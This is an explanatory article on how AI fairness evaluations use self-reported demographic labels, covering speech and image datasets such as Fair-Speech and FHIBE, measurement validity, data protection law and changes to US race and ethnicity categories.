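# Self-reported demographic labels in AI evaluation: what they measure and what they can show

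## What is a self-reported demographic label, and what is it used for?

A self-reported demographic label is a category that people choose or write to describe themselves, such as an age band, a gender, an ethnicity or "native English speaker", and that a researcher stores with the data they supply. In AI evaluation, those data are usually speech recordings, photographs, or judgements of a model's outputs. Evaluators use the labels to find out whether a system works as well for some groups as for others. Everyone who supplies data for an evaluation is a participant, including speakers, who supply speech, and raters, who judge a model's outputs.

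### From the consent form to the results table

Speech recognition gives a simple example of where the label comes in. *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta paid 593 people in the United States to record voice commands. Suppose one of them is a 34-year-old woman who grew up speaking Spanish. She consents to researchers using both her recordings and her demographic details. She gives her age, gender and ethnicity, and says whether she considers herself a native speaker of English. When prompted on her phone to say how she would search for a song, she answers in her own words. Human transcribers write down exactly what she said. The evaluator then runs her recording through a speech recogniser and compares its output with the human transcript, which is treated as correct.

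The usual measure is the word error rate (WER), which is the number of words the recogniser substituted, deleted or inserted, divided by the number of words the speaker said. If the speaker says "play some jazz in the kitchen" and the recogniser writes "play sam jazz in kitchen", it has substituted one of the six words and deleted another, so the WER is 2/6, or about 33%.

Her answers on the form have had no effect so far, because the recogniser receives only sound. The evaluator uses these labels only at the last step, to sort the recordings into groups and calculate an error rate for each. For Whisper large-v2, a recogniser from OpenAI, Veliche and colleagues report a WER of 3.86% for women and 7.91% for men. Our speaker's commands would count towards the women's figure, as well as the row for ages 31 to 45 (7.48%), the row for Hispanic, Latino or Spanish speakers (3.9%) and the row for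 people whose first language is not English (3.78%). If she had ticked a different box, the recogniser would have made the same mistakes on her voice, but the evaluator would have counted them in a different row.

### What an average conceals

Suppose an evaluator tests a speech recogniser on 1,000 people who each say the same number of words. The error rate is 5% for 900 of them and 15% for the other 100, so the average is (900 × 5% + 100 × 15%) ÷ 1,000 = 6%. A developer who sees only the average will probably assume that the system works about that well for everybody, although one person in ten gets three times as many errors as the rest. The average can also fall while the smaller group's error rate rises. If an update cuts the larger group's error rate to 4% and raises the smaller group's to 20%, the average falls to 5.6% and the update looks like an improvement.

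Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, give an extreme example: a system that is right on all 90 data points from one group and wrong on all 10 from another still scores 90% overall. Disaggregated evaluation reveals such differences by reporting performance separately for each group. The difference between two groups' figures is the group gap, which is ten percentage points if their error rates are 5% and 15%. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly requires separate clinical trial results by race, gender and age. Barocas and colleagues cite a study by Koenecke and others in which five commercial speech recognisers had much higher word error rates for Black speakers than for white speakers. Evaluators can use such a finding to hold a developer to account, decide whether to keep using a system, or work out what needs fixing. If they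 have no record of who belongs to which group, they can only calculate the overall error rate.

Splitting people by one label at a time can hide a gap, just as an overall average can. Evaluators therefore also look at intersectional groups, whose members share two or more labels, such as Black women aged 18 to 30. The best-known case is Gender Shades, a study of three commercial programs that classify faces by gender. All three had higher error rates for women with darker skin than for women overall or people with darker skin overall.

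A gap between groups in the table does not show what caused it. When the US standards agency NIST tested face recognition programs, the programs failed to match two photographs of the same person more often for Asian people than for Black or white people. NIST noted that the groups also differed in the time between the two photographs, and a longer wait makes a match harder. This problem is called confounding, where a gap between groups arises because they also differ in something else that affects performance.

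### Two uses of the label

In the examples so far, participants supply the test data, such as recordings of their voices or images of their faces, and their labels are used to group the test items. Evaluators also collect labels from raters, who might judge whether a chatbot's answer is rude or which of two answers is more helpful. These labels are used to group the raters' judgements. There is no reference, such as a transcript, to check those judgements against, so a difference between groups of raters is a difference in judgement and doesn't necessarily mean that the model served one group worse.

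The mix of raters can change a model's score even when its answers stay the same. Suppose 90% of raters in group A and 60% in group B find the answers acceptable. The model scores 84% if four-fifths of the raters are from group A, but 75% if the groups are the same size. An evaluator who didn't ask raters which group they belong to would have no way to notice this effect.

Researchers also ask annotators about their own demographics. For *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021), crowdworkers labelled the gender and skin colour of people in photographs, and the researchers invited them to disclose their own gender and race. At least about 97% answered each question. The workforce was 77.1% white and 63.2% male, and the researchers examined whether workers' own groups influenced their labels. The same concern applies to people who rate a model's outputs.

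An evaluator needs a speaker's ethnicity or first language to indicate something about how the speaker sounds, such as an accent or a dialect. For raters, the same label has to indicate how they see things, which is much harder to define.

### Where a label can come from

The captioning study contains two kinds of label, since the workers described themselves and also described strangers. Four kinds are in common use:

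- A self-reported label is a category that participants chose or wrote for themselves.
- An observed label is a category that another person assigned after looking at or listening to the participant, as when annotators for the image benchmark *FACET* (2023) recorded people's "perceived" skin tone.
- An inferred label is a category that software predicted from a name, an address, a face or a voice.
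- An administratively recorded label is a category that an institution already has on file, such as the sex on a passport.

The four labels can differ for the same person. A man with one Black and one white parent might tick "Black" on a form, look Hispanic to a stranger, be classified as white by software that uses surnames and postcodes, and be listed as "other" in a hospital's records. This disagreement doesn't mean that three of the labels are wrong. In *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) draw on the sociology of race to distinguish the race people select on an official form from the race others take them to be, as different dimensions of racial identity. An evaluator who collects only self-reported race can miss discrimination that depends on perceived race.

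Self-report is also a matter of degree. *Participatory and Inclusive Demographic Data Guidelines*, which McCullough and Villeneuve wrote for the non-profit Partnership on AI, places methods of collecting demographic data on a continuum from inference, which gives the person no say, to a blank space where they write their own answer. Multiple-choice questions fall somewhere in the middle, because the participant chooses from options that somebody else wrote.

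### What can be wrong with a label

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought terms that social scientists have long used to describe faulty measurements into the study of AI.

Reliability is how consistently the same person receives the same label when asked again. If someone ticks "native speaker" in March and "non-native speaker" in June, the answer is unreliable. Validity is how well a label captures the characteristic it is used to stand for. Ethnicity, for instance, has limited validity as a stand-in for skin tone because people who tick the same box vary widely in skin tone. A label can be reliable without being valid. A participant may give the same ethnicity every year for a decade, and an evaluator who infers skin tone from that answer may still be wrong every time. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is always a matter of degree. It also depends on the purpose,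 so the same answer can be good evidence of how people see themselves and poor evidence of how they sound.

Misclassification occurs when a participant's label differs from the group the evaluator means to study, as when a man of 50 is recorded in the 18 to 30 age group. A participant may be placed in the wrong category even though the right one was available, or none of the categories may fit. Some participants are impostors, who knowingly claim an identity that is not theirs, usually to qualify for payment.

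How much harm a measurement error does depends on its pattern. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, repeats the standard division of measurement errors into random and systematic ones. If somebody measures a person's height many times with an unbiased ruler, the errors are random and the average settles on the true height. Heights on dating websites have systematic errors. Jacobs and Wallach cite research by Toma and colleagues, who found that both men and women overstate their height there, but that men do so more often and by more. Anyone who compared men with women using those profiles would overestimate the difference between them, however many profiles they collected. With categories, even random errors put some people in the wrong group and blur the comparison. But evaluators should worry most about errors whose size depends on the group,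 as on the dating sites.

A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that allows for chance in who took part. If a study were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the resulting 95% intervals would contain the true value. Veliche and colleagues estimated that one recogniser's word error rate was 1.39 times as high for men as for women, with a 95% interval from 1.26 to 1.53. The whole interval lies above 1, the ratio that would mean no difference. For speakers aged 23 to 30 compared with those aged 18 to 22, the ratio was 1.18, but the interval ran from 0.98 to 1.41, so the data are compatible with no difference. These intervals don't account for labelling errors, and could be just as narrow if a tenth of the speakers were in the wrong group.

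### Why evaluators came to prefer self-report

For years, the people who built image datasets mostly decided for themselves what race and gender to assign to the people in the pictures. Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020), in *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, reviewed the documentation of 92 image databases for facial analysis. Of these, 33 labeled each image with gender, and 15 of those also labeled race. Only four of the 33 databases' creators explained where the gender labels came from, and six of the 15 explained where the race labels came from.

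Some of the accounts that did exist raised doubts about the labels. One database had two gendered labels, "male" and "attractive woman". In another, the original records gave inconsistent races for 33 people. The team settled some of these cases by taking the majority entry and others by looking at the photographs until they broadly agreed. They labeled the rest "Other".

One of the critics' two objections was that documentation can misdescribe what a label records. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), race labels that annotators assign from a photograph record the race the annotator perceives, but the documentation tends to present them as facts about the person. *One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021) describes a field in which researchers either take racial categories for granted or rely on knowing them when they see them.

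The other reason to use self-reported labels is ethical, and it would hold even if annotators guessed well. On this view, it is up to each person to say who they are. Andrus and Villeneuve describe how people can feel invalidated and rejected when a system gets their identity wrong, and they point to face datasets with only two genders, which misrepresent everyone who identifies with neither. McCullough and Villeneuve make the right to self-identification the first of their four guiding principles. Self-report also matters for consent, because a participant who fills in a form at least knows what information the researchers hold, whereas a person whose photograph a stranger has labelled may never learn of it. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, count this awareness among the benefits of self-report. They also let participants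 withdraw their data at any time and keep the payment.

The ethical argument is strong, but it is about who has the authority to assign a label. It doesn't establish whether the label tracks whatever makes a recogniser or a face detector fail, since neither has access to how people see themselves. Andrus and Villeneuve expect self-report to give the most accurate labels but also the sparsest, because many people decline to answer. Members of groups with a history of being surveilled have good reason to decline, and those are often the groups an evaluator most wants to study.

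Deferring to participants also means giving up a check on their answers. Xiang and colleagues let quality checkers record a second opinion on visible traits such as apparent eye colour, without overwriting the participant's answer. They told the checkers to leave pronouns alone, and their own manual review of the images did not cover pronouns or ancestry either, so they had only the participant's word for those labels.

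## How do evaluation datasets ask people who they are?

A self-reported label depends on both the form and the person who fills it in. Suppose a 70-year-old Native American woman volunteers for three studies. Fair-Speech, the set of voice commands that Veliche and colleagues collected at Meta, has a category for her ethnicity but excludes everyone over 65. FairLENS, which Wang, Cusick and colleagues (2024) built to test speech recognisers for police work, has an age group for her but no category for her ethnicity. Xiang and colleagues, who assembled Sony's image benchmark FHIBE, would ask for her pronouns and ancestry rather than her gender and ethnicity.

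### Fair-Speech

The 593 speakers in Fair-Speech recorded 26,471 commands, about 45 each, on subjects such as music, messaging and phone calls. Veliche and colleagues publish the answer categories but not the wording of the questions.

| Label | Categories (number of speakers) |
|---|---|
| Age | 18–22 (84); 23–30 (95); 31–45 (285); 46–65 (129) |
| Gender | Female (321); male (272) |
| Ethnicity | Black or African American (180); White (124); Native American, American Indian, or Alaska Native (105); Asian, South Asian or Asian American (82); Hispanic, Latino or Spanish (63); Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander (22); Middle Eastern or North African (17) |
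| "Geographic variation" | Low, up to $50,000 (335); medium, $50,000–$100,000 (217); affluent, over $100,000 (41) |
| "Linguistic variation" | First language English (482); another first language (111) |

The numbers in each row add up to 593, so every speaker has exactly one label of each kind. Either everyone answered every question, or the researchers removed those who didn't. Veliche and colleagues explain that they left out speakers over 65 and speakers who identified as non-binary because they had too few of either. Those speakers cannot be among the 593, because the age and gender rows would then add up to less than the total. A 30-year-old non-binary speaker would therefore be missing from the ethnicity and income figures too. Veliche and colleagues don't report how many speakers they excluded in this way.

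The same sum shows that each speaker has only one ethnicity label. There is no category for people of mixed ethnicity and no "other". In the 2020 US census about 10% of people chose more than one race, so dozens of the speakers would probably have done the same, but Veliche and colleagues do not explain how they handled this. The form may have accepted only one answer, so that someone with a Black mother and a white father had to pick. Or it may have accepted several, and the researchers then excluded speakers who gave more than one or chose a single answer for them, which would make the label no longer entirely self-reported.

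In *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* (Herron, Rossato and colleagues, 2026), the table row headed "geographic variation" lists bands of yearly income, a label the paper also calls "socio-economic background". A reader who saw only the row heading could mistake a difference between rich and poor speakers for a difference between regions. The paper also gives two sizes for the top income band, 50 speakers in the text and 41 in the table, and only 41 brings the row's total to 593. It describes the native-speaker label in two different ways as well.

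Meta checked the transcripts much more carefully than the demographic labels. Outside vendors transcribed each recording until three versions agreed, and Meta's linguists resolved the 10% where no three did. Other specialists audited 650 doubtful rows. A linguist then scored 200 random transcripts and found an error rate of 1.47%. Veliche and colleagues describe no check of the demographic labels and give no error rate for them, although one wrong label puts all of a speaker's commands in the wrong group.

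The public files also have no speaker identifiers. Herron, Rossato and colleagues needed to keep each person's recordings together, so they treated every distinct combination of labels as one speaker, which gave them 146 "speakers" instead of 593. Leaving out identifiers helps protect privacy, but an outside evaluator who finds 40 commands from a small intersectional group can't easily tell whether they come from one person or several.

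### How the other datasets differ

Meta's video dataset Casual Conversations has no ethnicity label. In the first version, described in Meta's *Shedding light on fairness in AI with a new data set*, 3,011 participants gave their own age and gender, and trained annotators judged their apparent skin tone. For the second version, Porgali, Albiero and colleagues recorded 5,567 paid participants in seven countries and asked about age, gender, language or dialect, disability, location and physical features. Seven of its 11 categories are self-reported, according to Engadget's *Meta's newest AI fairness benchmark measures even more granular bias markers*. The American list of ethnicities would not have transferred easily to Brazil, India or Vietnam, three of the seven countries, which may be one reason to ask about language and location instead.

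Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of speech from volunteers, collects less demographic detail, and some recordings lack labels. The version used in *FairSSD* (2024), a study of synthetic-speech detectors, records gender as male, female or other and age by decade. *FairSSD* used only recordings with gender, age and accent labels. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, name Common Voice among the collections whose demographic labels are too unreliable for measuring bias.

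The audio company Sonos built its dataset around accent. *Sonos Voice Control Bias Assessment Dataset* (2024) describes about 170,000 music requests from 1,038 speakers of North American English. Six of the dataset's eight "dialect" categories are regions of the United States, such as New England and the South. The other two, "Asian" and "Latino", are for non-native speakers whose first language is an Asian language or Spanish.

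Herron, Richard and colleagues point out that the "Asian" category in the Sonos data combines speakers from South Asia and East Asia, and that the dataset's creators acknowledge this makes the results hard to interpret. Native Tamil speakers and native Korean speakers pronounce English very differently. The category also differs from the similar one in Fair-Speech, which is an ethnicity. A woman who grew up in Texas with Korean parents and English as her first language would count as Asian in Fair-Speech but as Southern in Sonos, so the two "Asian" error rates describe different groups of people. Sonos has a separate ethnicity label, but only for a small portion of its speakers.

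FairLENS has more than 2,300 native English speakers, who identified their own sex, age, race and accent. Wang and colleagues offered four races, which they say cover about 95% of the US population, and five regional accents. They based the three age groups (up to 18, 19 to 55, and 56 or over) on how voices change with age. Pitch falls quickly before adulthood, stays almost steady for decades and rises slowly from somewhere between 50 and 60. Fair-Speech's four age groups all lie between 18 and 65, mostly within the steady period. Herron, Richard and colleagues note that Fair-Speech lacks children and old people, the two age groups whose voices are a reason to expect different error rates.

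FHIBE gives participants the most freedom in how they answer. Its 1,981 subjects come from 81 countries and areas. Xiang and colleagues asked for pronouns instead of sex or gender identity, which can be sensitive, because people tend to use pronouns in public. They asked about ancestry instead of race because racial categories vary from country to country. Participants could give several answers and could type their own if none of the options fitted. The researchers coded typed answers as "Not Listed" and kept the text private. Because most attributes can change, participants reported all of them except ancestry again for each photograph.

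Allowing several answers records people's answers faithfully, but it makes the groups overlap, which can make differences between related groups look smaller. Someone who selects two subregions of ancestry counts in both, and someone who selects only "Africa" counts in every African subregion. Suppose a face detector fails on 10% of 100 images of people who chose only one subregion, 20% of 100 images of people who chose only another, and 15% of 50 images of people who chose both. Counting the 50 shared images in each group changes the failure rates to 11.7% and 18.3%, so the gap falls from 10 percentage points to 6.7.

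Xiang and colleagues also describe more checks than the creators of the speech datasets do. Reviewers looked for contradictions, such as a landmark in a photograph that didn't match the stated location. Even so, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) states that the team had to take age and pronouns at face value.

| Dataset | Gender or sex | Age | Ethnicity or ancestry | Language or accent | Answers, gaps and checks |
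|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-Speech | Female, male | Four bands, 18–65 | Seven ethnicities | First language | One ethnicity each; no blanks; no described check of labels |
| Casual Conversations v1 | Self-reported gender | Self-reported | None | None | Annotators added skin tone |
| Casual Conversations v2 | Self-reported gender | Self-reported | None | Language or dialect | Annotators added skin tone and voice timbre |
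| Common Voice | Male, female, other | Decades | None | Accent | Some recordings lack labels |
| Sonos | Male, female | Five bands, 9–100 | For a small portion of speakers | Six US regions, "Asian", "Latino" | Most speakers have no ethnicity label |
| FairLENS | Female, male | Three bands | Four races | Five US regions | Researchers tracked group sizes and recruited to fill gaps |
| FHIBE | Six pronoun categories | Whole years, 18–75 | 20 subregions in five regions | None | Several answers; free text; some "prefer not to say" options; checks for contradictions |

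### Labels from a stored profile

Some evaluators recruit through a company such as Prolific and download participants' demographic answers from its profiles instead of asking the questions themselves. Prolific finds paid participants for online studies and keeps a profile of each one. It has several hundred filters, on topics from first language to political affiliation. It requires only two answers, age and current country of residence, and verifies both. Most of the others are self-reported, and participants can leave them blank.

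The column headings in a download can mislead a researcher who doesn't know what participants were asked. According to Prolific's *Export demographic data*, the "Sex" column contains answers to the question "What is your sex, as recorded on legal/official documents?" Gender identity is a separate question, so a trans woman whose passport still lists her as male could truthfully answer the two differently. The export also has a column for "simplified" ethnicity, with values such as White, Black, Asian, Mixed and Other. Unlike Fair-Speech, it has a category for people of mixed ethnicity, but that category puts a participant with Chinese and white parents in the same group as one with Black and white parents.

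A stored answer may be months or years older than the recording or judgement it accompanies. Prolific now exports each profile as it stood when the participant took the study. For studies run before mid-August 2022, it exports the profile as it stood at the time of the download, so a label may be newer than the data it describes. Some answers expire, and the export then shows "DATA_EXPIRED" instead of a label. Researchers cannot fill such gaps afterwards with answers to questions they didn't select before the study. Prolific recommends that they include any crucial question in their own survey.

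Prolific also suggests avoiding blanks by adding the question as a filter and selecting every possible answer. The study then recruits only people who have answered the question, so the column is complete. People who prefer not to disclose their ethnicity are still missing, but their absence can't be seen in the data.

Researchers can test some profile answers directly, such as those about colour vision, but they have no such test for ethnicity or gender. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) asked people to judge whether images had been altered. The study used Prolific profiles to exclude anyone who was colour-blind or not fluent in English, and then tested the remaining participants' colour vision and comprehension.

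### What happens to the answers afterwards

Once the answers are in, evaluators decide which groups to report. The main pressure on them is sample size. Herron, Richard and colleagues estimate how many speakers each group needs for a comparison of two word error rates:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

Here δ is the difference the evaluator wants to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of error rates across speakers. The other two numbers correspond to 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With a difference of 10 percentage points and a standard deviation of 15, each group needs about 35 speakers. Fair-Speech's Middle Eastern and Pacific Islander groups, with 17 and 22 speakers, are too small. Detecting a difference of five points requires about 141 speakers per group, and only the Black group, of the seven ethnic groups, has that many. Recording more commands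 from the same people helps only a little, because the differences between speakers remain.

One remedy for small groups is to combine them into an "other" category. Herron, Richard and colleagues consider this reasonable when the alternative is no result at all, but accept that it hides the groups it combines, as an overall average does. In FairLENS's recordings of dialogue, two speakers share one label. Wang and colleagues had too few pairs of a teenager and an older person, or of a Western and a Midland speaker, so they put such pairs in "Other".

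Later users of a dataset often regroup it, and not always in the same way. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026) divides the Sonos speakers into "Young" (9 to 28), "Adult" (29 to 54) and "Senior" (55 to 100) to match Common Voice. *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings of self-supervised speech recognition* (2026) divides them into children and adults and drops everyone over 54 because that group is so varied, which leaves 951 speakers. A 20-year-old is therefore grouped with nine-year-olds in the first paper but counted as an adult in the second, which leaves out 60-year-olds altogether. The two papers' results for age are not comparable, even though the speakers' answers are the same.

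Non-binary people are excluded particularly often. Fair-Speech leaves them out before release. Casual Conversations includes them, but when Wang and colleagues compared its make-up with that of FairLENS, they counted only men and women because there were so few participants of other genders. Each decision can be defended on statistical grounds, but together they leave evaluators with almost no evidence about how well these systems work for non-binary people.

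Small intersectional groups cause the same problem even in a large dataset. FHIBE's images fall into 1,234 combinations of age group, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone, and the median combination has nine images. When Xiang and colleagues looked for the groups with the best and worst results, they considered only those with at least ten subjects.

Participants can also take themselves out of a comparison. FHIBE offers "prefer not to say" for pronouns, detailed ancestry, disability and pregnancy. In an earlier Meta study of 867 speakers, described in *Improving fairness and robustness in speech recognition*, all the demographic questions were optional. People who decline still count towards the overall average, but not towards any group's figure. Suppose 40 of a group's 200 speakers decline to give their ethnicity, and a recogniser makes errors on 20% of their words but only 10% of the other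 160 speakers' words. The group's true error rate is 12%, but the evaluator will report 10%. If those who decline resemble those who answer, their absence only makes the group smaller. The evaluator can compare the two sets of people on error rate, and on any question they did answer, but only if the dataset keeps the people who declined.

### Legal limits on asking about ethnicity

European law regulates data on ethnicity more strictly than data on age or gender. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin and health, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or scientific research under suitable safeguards. Xiang and colleagues designed FHIBE's consent forms to comply with the GDPR. Data protection law also covers labels that somebody else collected. Prolific warns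 researchers that participants' profile data count as personal data under UK law even when they don't directly identify anyone.

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows a company that provides a "high-risk" AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, to process special-category data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The company may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. It may not pass the special-category data to anyone else and must delete them once it has corrected the bias, so the permission suits an internal audit but not a public dataset.

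In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and models, and to the organisations that deploy them. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The original wording would not cover the maker of an ordinary voice assistant, so evaluators should check which text is in force before they rely on the permission.

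France is stricter in practice. Its 1978 data protection act prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, with exceptions that include explicit consent. Herron, Richard and colleagues cite the act as a law that forbids the analysis of ethnic minorities, which overstates the prohibition. In 2007 the Constitutional Council ruled that studies of diversity and discrimination may use objective data but may not be based on ethnic origin or race. In its commentary on the ruling, the Council left room for questions about people's own sense of belonging. French official surveys usually ask where people and their parents were born. An evaluator who asked the same questions could compare the children of Algerian immigrants with other speakers, but could not identify Black speakers whose families have been French for generations.

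Legal caution affects who appears in the data as well as what they are asked. Xiang and colleagues found that earlier consent-based datasets had no images from the EU, and only 4.4% of FHIBE's images come from Europe. Hutiri and Hoag report that the project excluded residents of mainland China and of four US states: California, Illinois, Texas and Washington. They give no reason for the exclusions, but Illinois, Texas and Washington have laws on biometric data, and California has a broad privacy law. Those four states are home to more than a quarter of Americans and a large share of the country's Asian and Hispanic populations.

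## What do ethnicity, gender and age categories measure?

A speech recogniser never receives the speaker's ethnicity, so a higher error rate for one ethnic group means that the label correlates with something in the recordings, such as dialect or noise from cheap microphones. The same is true for gender and age labels, and for face detectors, which receive photographs.

### Ethnicity

An ethnicity label may stand for a person's sense of identity, ancestry, appearance to strangers, skin tone or dialect. A woman who ticks "Black or African American" has told the evaluator how she identifies, but the evaluator can only guess at the rest. A woman who grew up in London with Nigerian parents before moving to Atlanta could tick the same box as a woman whose family has lived in rural Georgia for two centuries. They have different accents, and a speech recogniser that makes many errors on one may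 make few on the other.

| What the label may stand for | Could it affect a speech recogniser? | Could it affect a face or image model? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: the group a person feels part of | Indirectly, through how the person chooses to speak | Indirectly, through hairstyle, dress or make-up |
| Ancestry: where a person's forebears came from | Very little, because people learn accents from those around them | Yes, through inherited features |
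| Perceived race: the group strangers take a person to belong to | Not directly | Yes, if the model learned from labels that strangers assigned |
| Skin tone | No | Yes, through exposure and contrast |
| Dialect | Yes, through pronunciation, vocabulary and grammar | No |

Researchers don't agree on how to use the terms race and ethnicity. Lu, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research*, describe race as a social and political division based on perceived physical differences, and ethnicity as a shared culture that includes language, religion and diet. By those definitions, someone testing a speech recogniser needs data on ethnicity, while someone testing a face detector needs something closer to race or ancestry. In practice, evaluators often use a single question for both purposes.

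How well self-reported race matches appearance depends on the group. Lu and colleagues cite a US health survey in which self-reported and observed race agreed for 98% of White participants and 96% of Black participants, but for only 35% of Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders. In a study of several Latin American countries, only 61% of interviewers' classifications matched the respondents' own. Evaluators can therefore use self-reported race as a fairly good guide to how Black and White Americans look, but it is a poor guide for many other people.

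Perceived race can also have effects that a question about identity does not capture. Lu and colleagues report that people whom others see as White are more likely to describe their health as very good or excellent, regardless of how they identify their own race.

The same word can also refer to different people in different countries. Mickel (2024) points out in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness* that Australians use "Black" for Aboriginal people, whom Americans would not usually put in that category. South Africans have a separate category, "coloured", for many people of mixed African ancestry who would count as Black in the United States. In the Dominican Republic, people use "Black" to describe Haitians, so a dark-skinned Dominican who moves to New York may well choose another category. If an evaluator pooled answers from these countries, the "Black" group would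 contain people who share neither a dialect nor recent ancestry.

### How the options shape the answer

Mickel notes that when AI datasets have more than two racial categories, the categories tend to resemble those in the US census. The census follows Statistical Policy Directive No. 15, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) standard for federal agencies. AI evaluators don't have to follow it, but the seven ethnicities in Fair-Speech match the seven categories in its latest version almost exactly. The main difference is that the federal standard lets people choose more than one category.

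The original 1977 standard had four races and a separate distinction between Hispanic and non-Hispanic people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026). It classified people of mixed background by "the category which most closely reflects the individual's recognition in his community", which is closer to perceived race than to identity. The 1997 revision made self-identification the preferred method, separated Asians from Pacific Islanders, and let people choose more than one race. Forms under the revised standard usually asked about race and Hispanic origin in separate questions.

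Many Hispanic people did not recognise themselves in any of the listed races. In the 2020 census, 43.5% of them, more than 23 million people, either gave no race or fell into "Some Other Race" alone, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024). The Census Bureau had tested a single question combining race and ethnicity in about 1.2 million households in 2015. Bentley and Jones, who led research on the census questions, report that about 70% of Hispanic respondents to the combined question chose only "Hispanic". When the questions were separate, 27% of Hispanic respondents skipped the race question on paper, but only about 2% did online.

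The combined question, which OMB adopted in 2024, reads "What is your race and/or ethnicity?" Respondents are instructed to select all that apply, and one selection counts as a complete answer. This format probably records identity better, but evaluators can learn less about appearance from it. A Cuban American who used to tick "Hispanic" in one question and "White" in the next may now tick only "Hispanic", a category whose members vary widely in skin tone.

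Critics worried most that Afro-Latinos might stop reporting that they are Black. The 2015 test found no significant difference between the two formats in the estimated number of Afro-Latinos. But when researchers later interviewed people who had chosen both "Hispanic or Latino" and "Black or African American" at recruitment, about half chose only "Hispanic or Latino" on the combined question. The same person can therefore end up in a different group when the layout of a form changes, although interviews like these can't show how common the problem is. OMB has made the issue a priority for research.

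The working group behind the 2024 revision wanted to add the words "Note, you may report more than one group" to encourage people of mixed background to give more than one answer. Further testing found that the note instead considerably reduced the number who did, so OMB left it out.

### The Middle Eastern or North African category

The 2024 standard also added a category for people of Middle Eastern or North African (MENA) origin, whom the 1997 standard classified as White. Maghbouleh, Schachter and Flores (2022), in *Middle Eastern and North African Americans may not be perceived*, examined whether Americans with this background see themselves as White, and whether others do. They repeated a Census Bureau experiment that included a MENA box on only some forms. Without the box, 80% of MENA participants chose "White" and 15% "Some Other Race" (Newsweek, *5 Years After Muslim Ban, Middle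 Eastern, North African Americans Remain Hidden*). With the box, 88% chose it (NPR Illinois, 2022). An evaluator who saw only the forms without the box would have concluded that most of these people considered themselves White.

Adding a Middle Eastern or North African (MENA) category doesn't settle who belongs in it. Some commenters on the standard wanted the category to include Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese, but in the 2015 test most people from those groups did not choose MENA when they had the option. The size of the group also depends on the definition. In *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?*, Meguerditchian (2026) estimates the 2024 population at 3.1 million based on reported ancestry alone, and at 5.2 million when birthplace, language, family relationships and race also count.

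The 2024 standard is still in force, but agencies have been slow to adopt it and may never have to. They originally had until March 2029 to comply. In September 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (2025) confirmed that the standard remained in effect and extended its deadlines. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported that the 2029 deadline had been extended by six months and that officials were considering whether to abandon the changes. In March 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (2026) gave agencies another year, until March 2027, to submit their plans.

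In September 2026, the Census Bureau proposed to stop asking about race and ethnicity in the 2030 census. Contreras (2026) explains in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* that the Bureau could still ask about them in other surveys and draw on government records. The public had filed nearly 150,000 comments on the proposal by mid-November, according to The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026).

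Evaluators will therefore find both the 1997 and the 2024 categories in their data for years. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 5% of words wrong for 900 people of European origin and 10% for 100 people of Middle Eastern origin, and that everyone says the same number of words. The 1997 categories count both groups as White, so the error rate for White speakers is 5.5%. The 2024 categories put the second group in a separate Middle Eastern or North African category, with an error rate of 10%, and the rate for White speakers falls to 5% although the recogniser hasn't changed.

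### What disappears when categories are merged

Evaluators who combine datasets or compare their results with official figures usually have to translate one set of categories into another. *Information Loss in Harmonizing Granular Race and Ethnicity Data* (Wang, Grossetta Nardini and colleagues, 2020) shows how much information this can lose. The study used questionnaires from 1,211 people over 40 in Puerto Rico, Barbados, Trinidad and Tobago, and the US Virgin Islands. The form had eight named categories, including "Caribbean", "East Indian", "Puerto Rican or Boricua" and "mixed or multiracial", and people could select as many as they liked, which allows 256 possible answers.

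The researchers then fitted the answers to the 1997 federal categories, which American funders of health research require. They put 338 people, or 27.9% of the participants, into "more than one race": 216 who had chosen two or more categories and 122 who had chosen only "mixed or multiracial". This gave the same label to a black Hispanic person from Puerto Rico and a Trinidadian with African and Indian ancestors, although the first probably grew up speaking Spanish and the second English. Another 117 people had chosen only "Caribbean", which has no counterpart in the federal list.

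Some of this loss is particular to the Caribbean, where mixed ancestry is common and American categories fit poorly. But evaluators anywhere who keep the original answers can merge them later, while they can't recover those answers from "more than one race".

Another method is to put each multiracial person into a single race. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* (Kidane Gebremeskel, Meeks and colleagues, 2026) describes "race bridging", in which a statistical model assigns the race. The model is trained on earlier surveys in which multiracial people had to pick one "primary" race. This keeps people out of a catch-all group, but the assigned races reflect the pressures that shaped those forced choices. The researchers also cite an estimate that 61% of Americans with a mixed racial background don't describe themselves as multiracial in surveys. Many people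 of mixed ancestry are therefore already in the single-race groups before any categories are merged.

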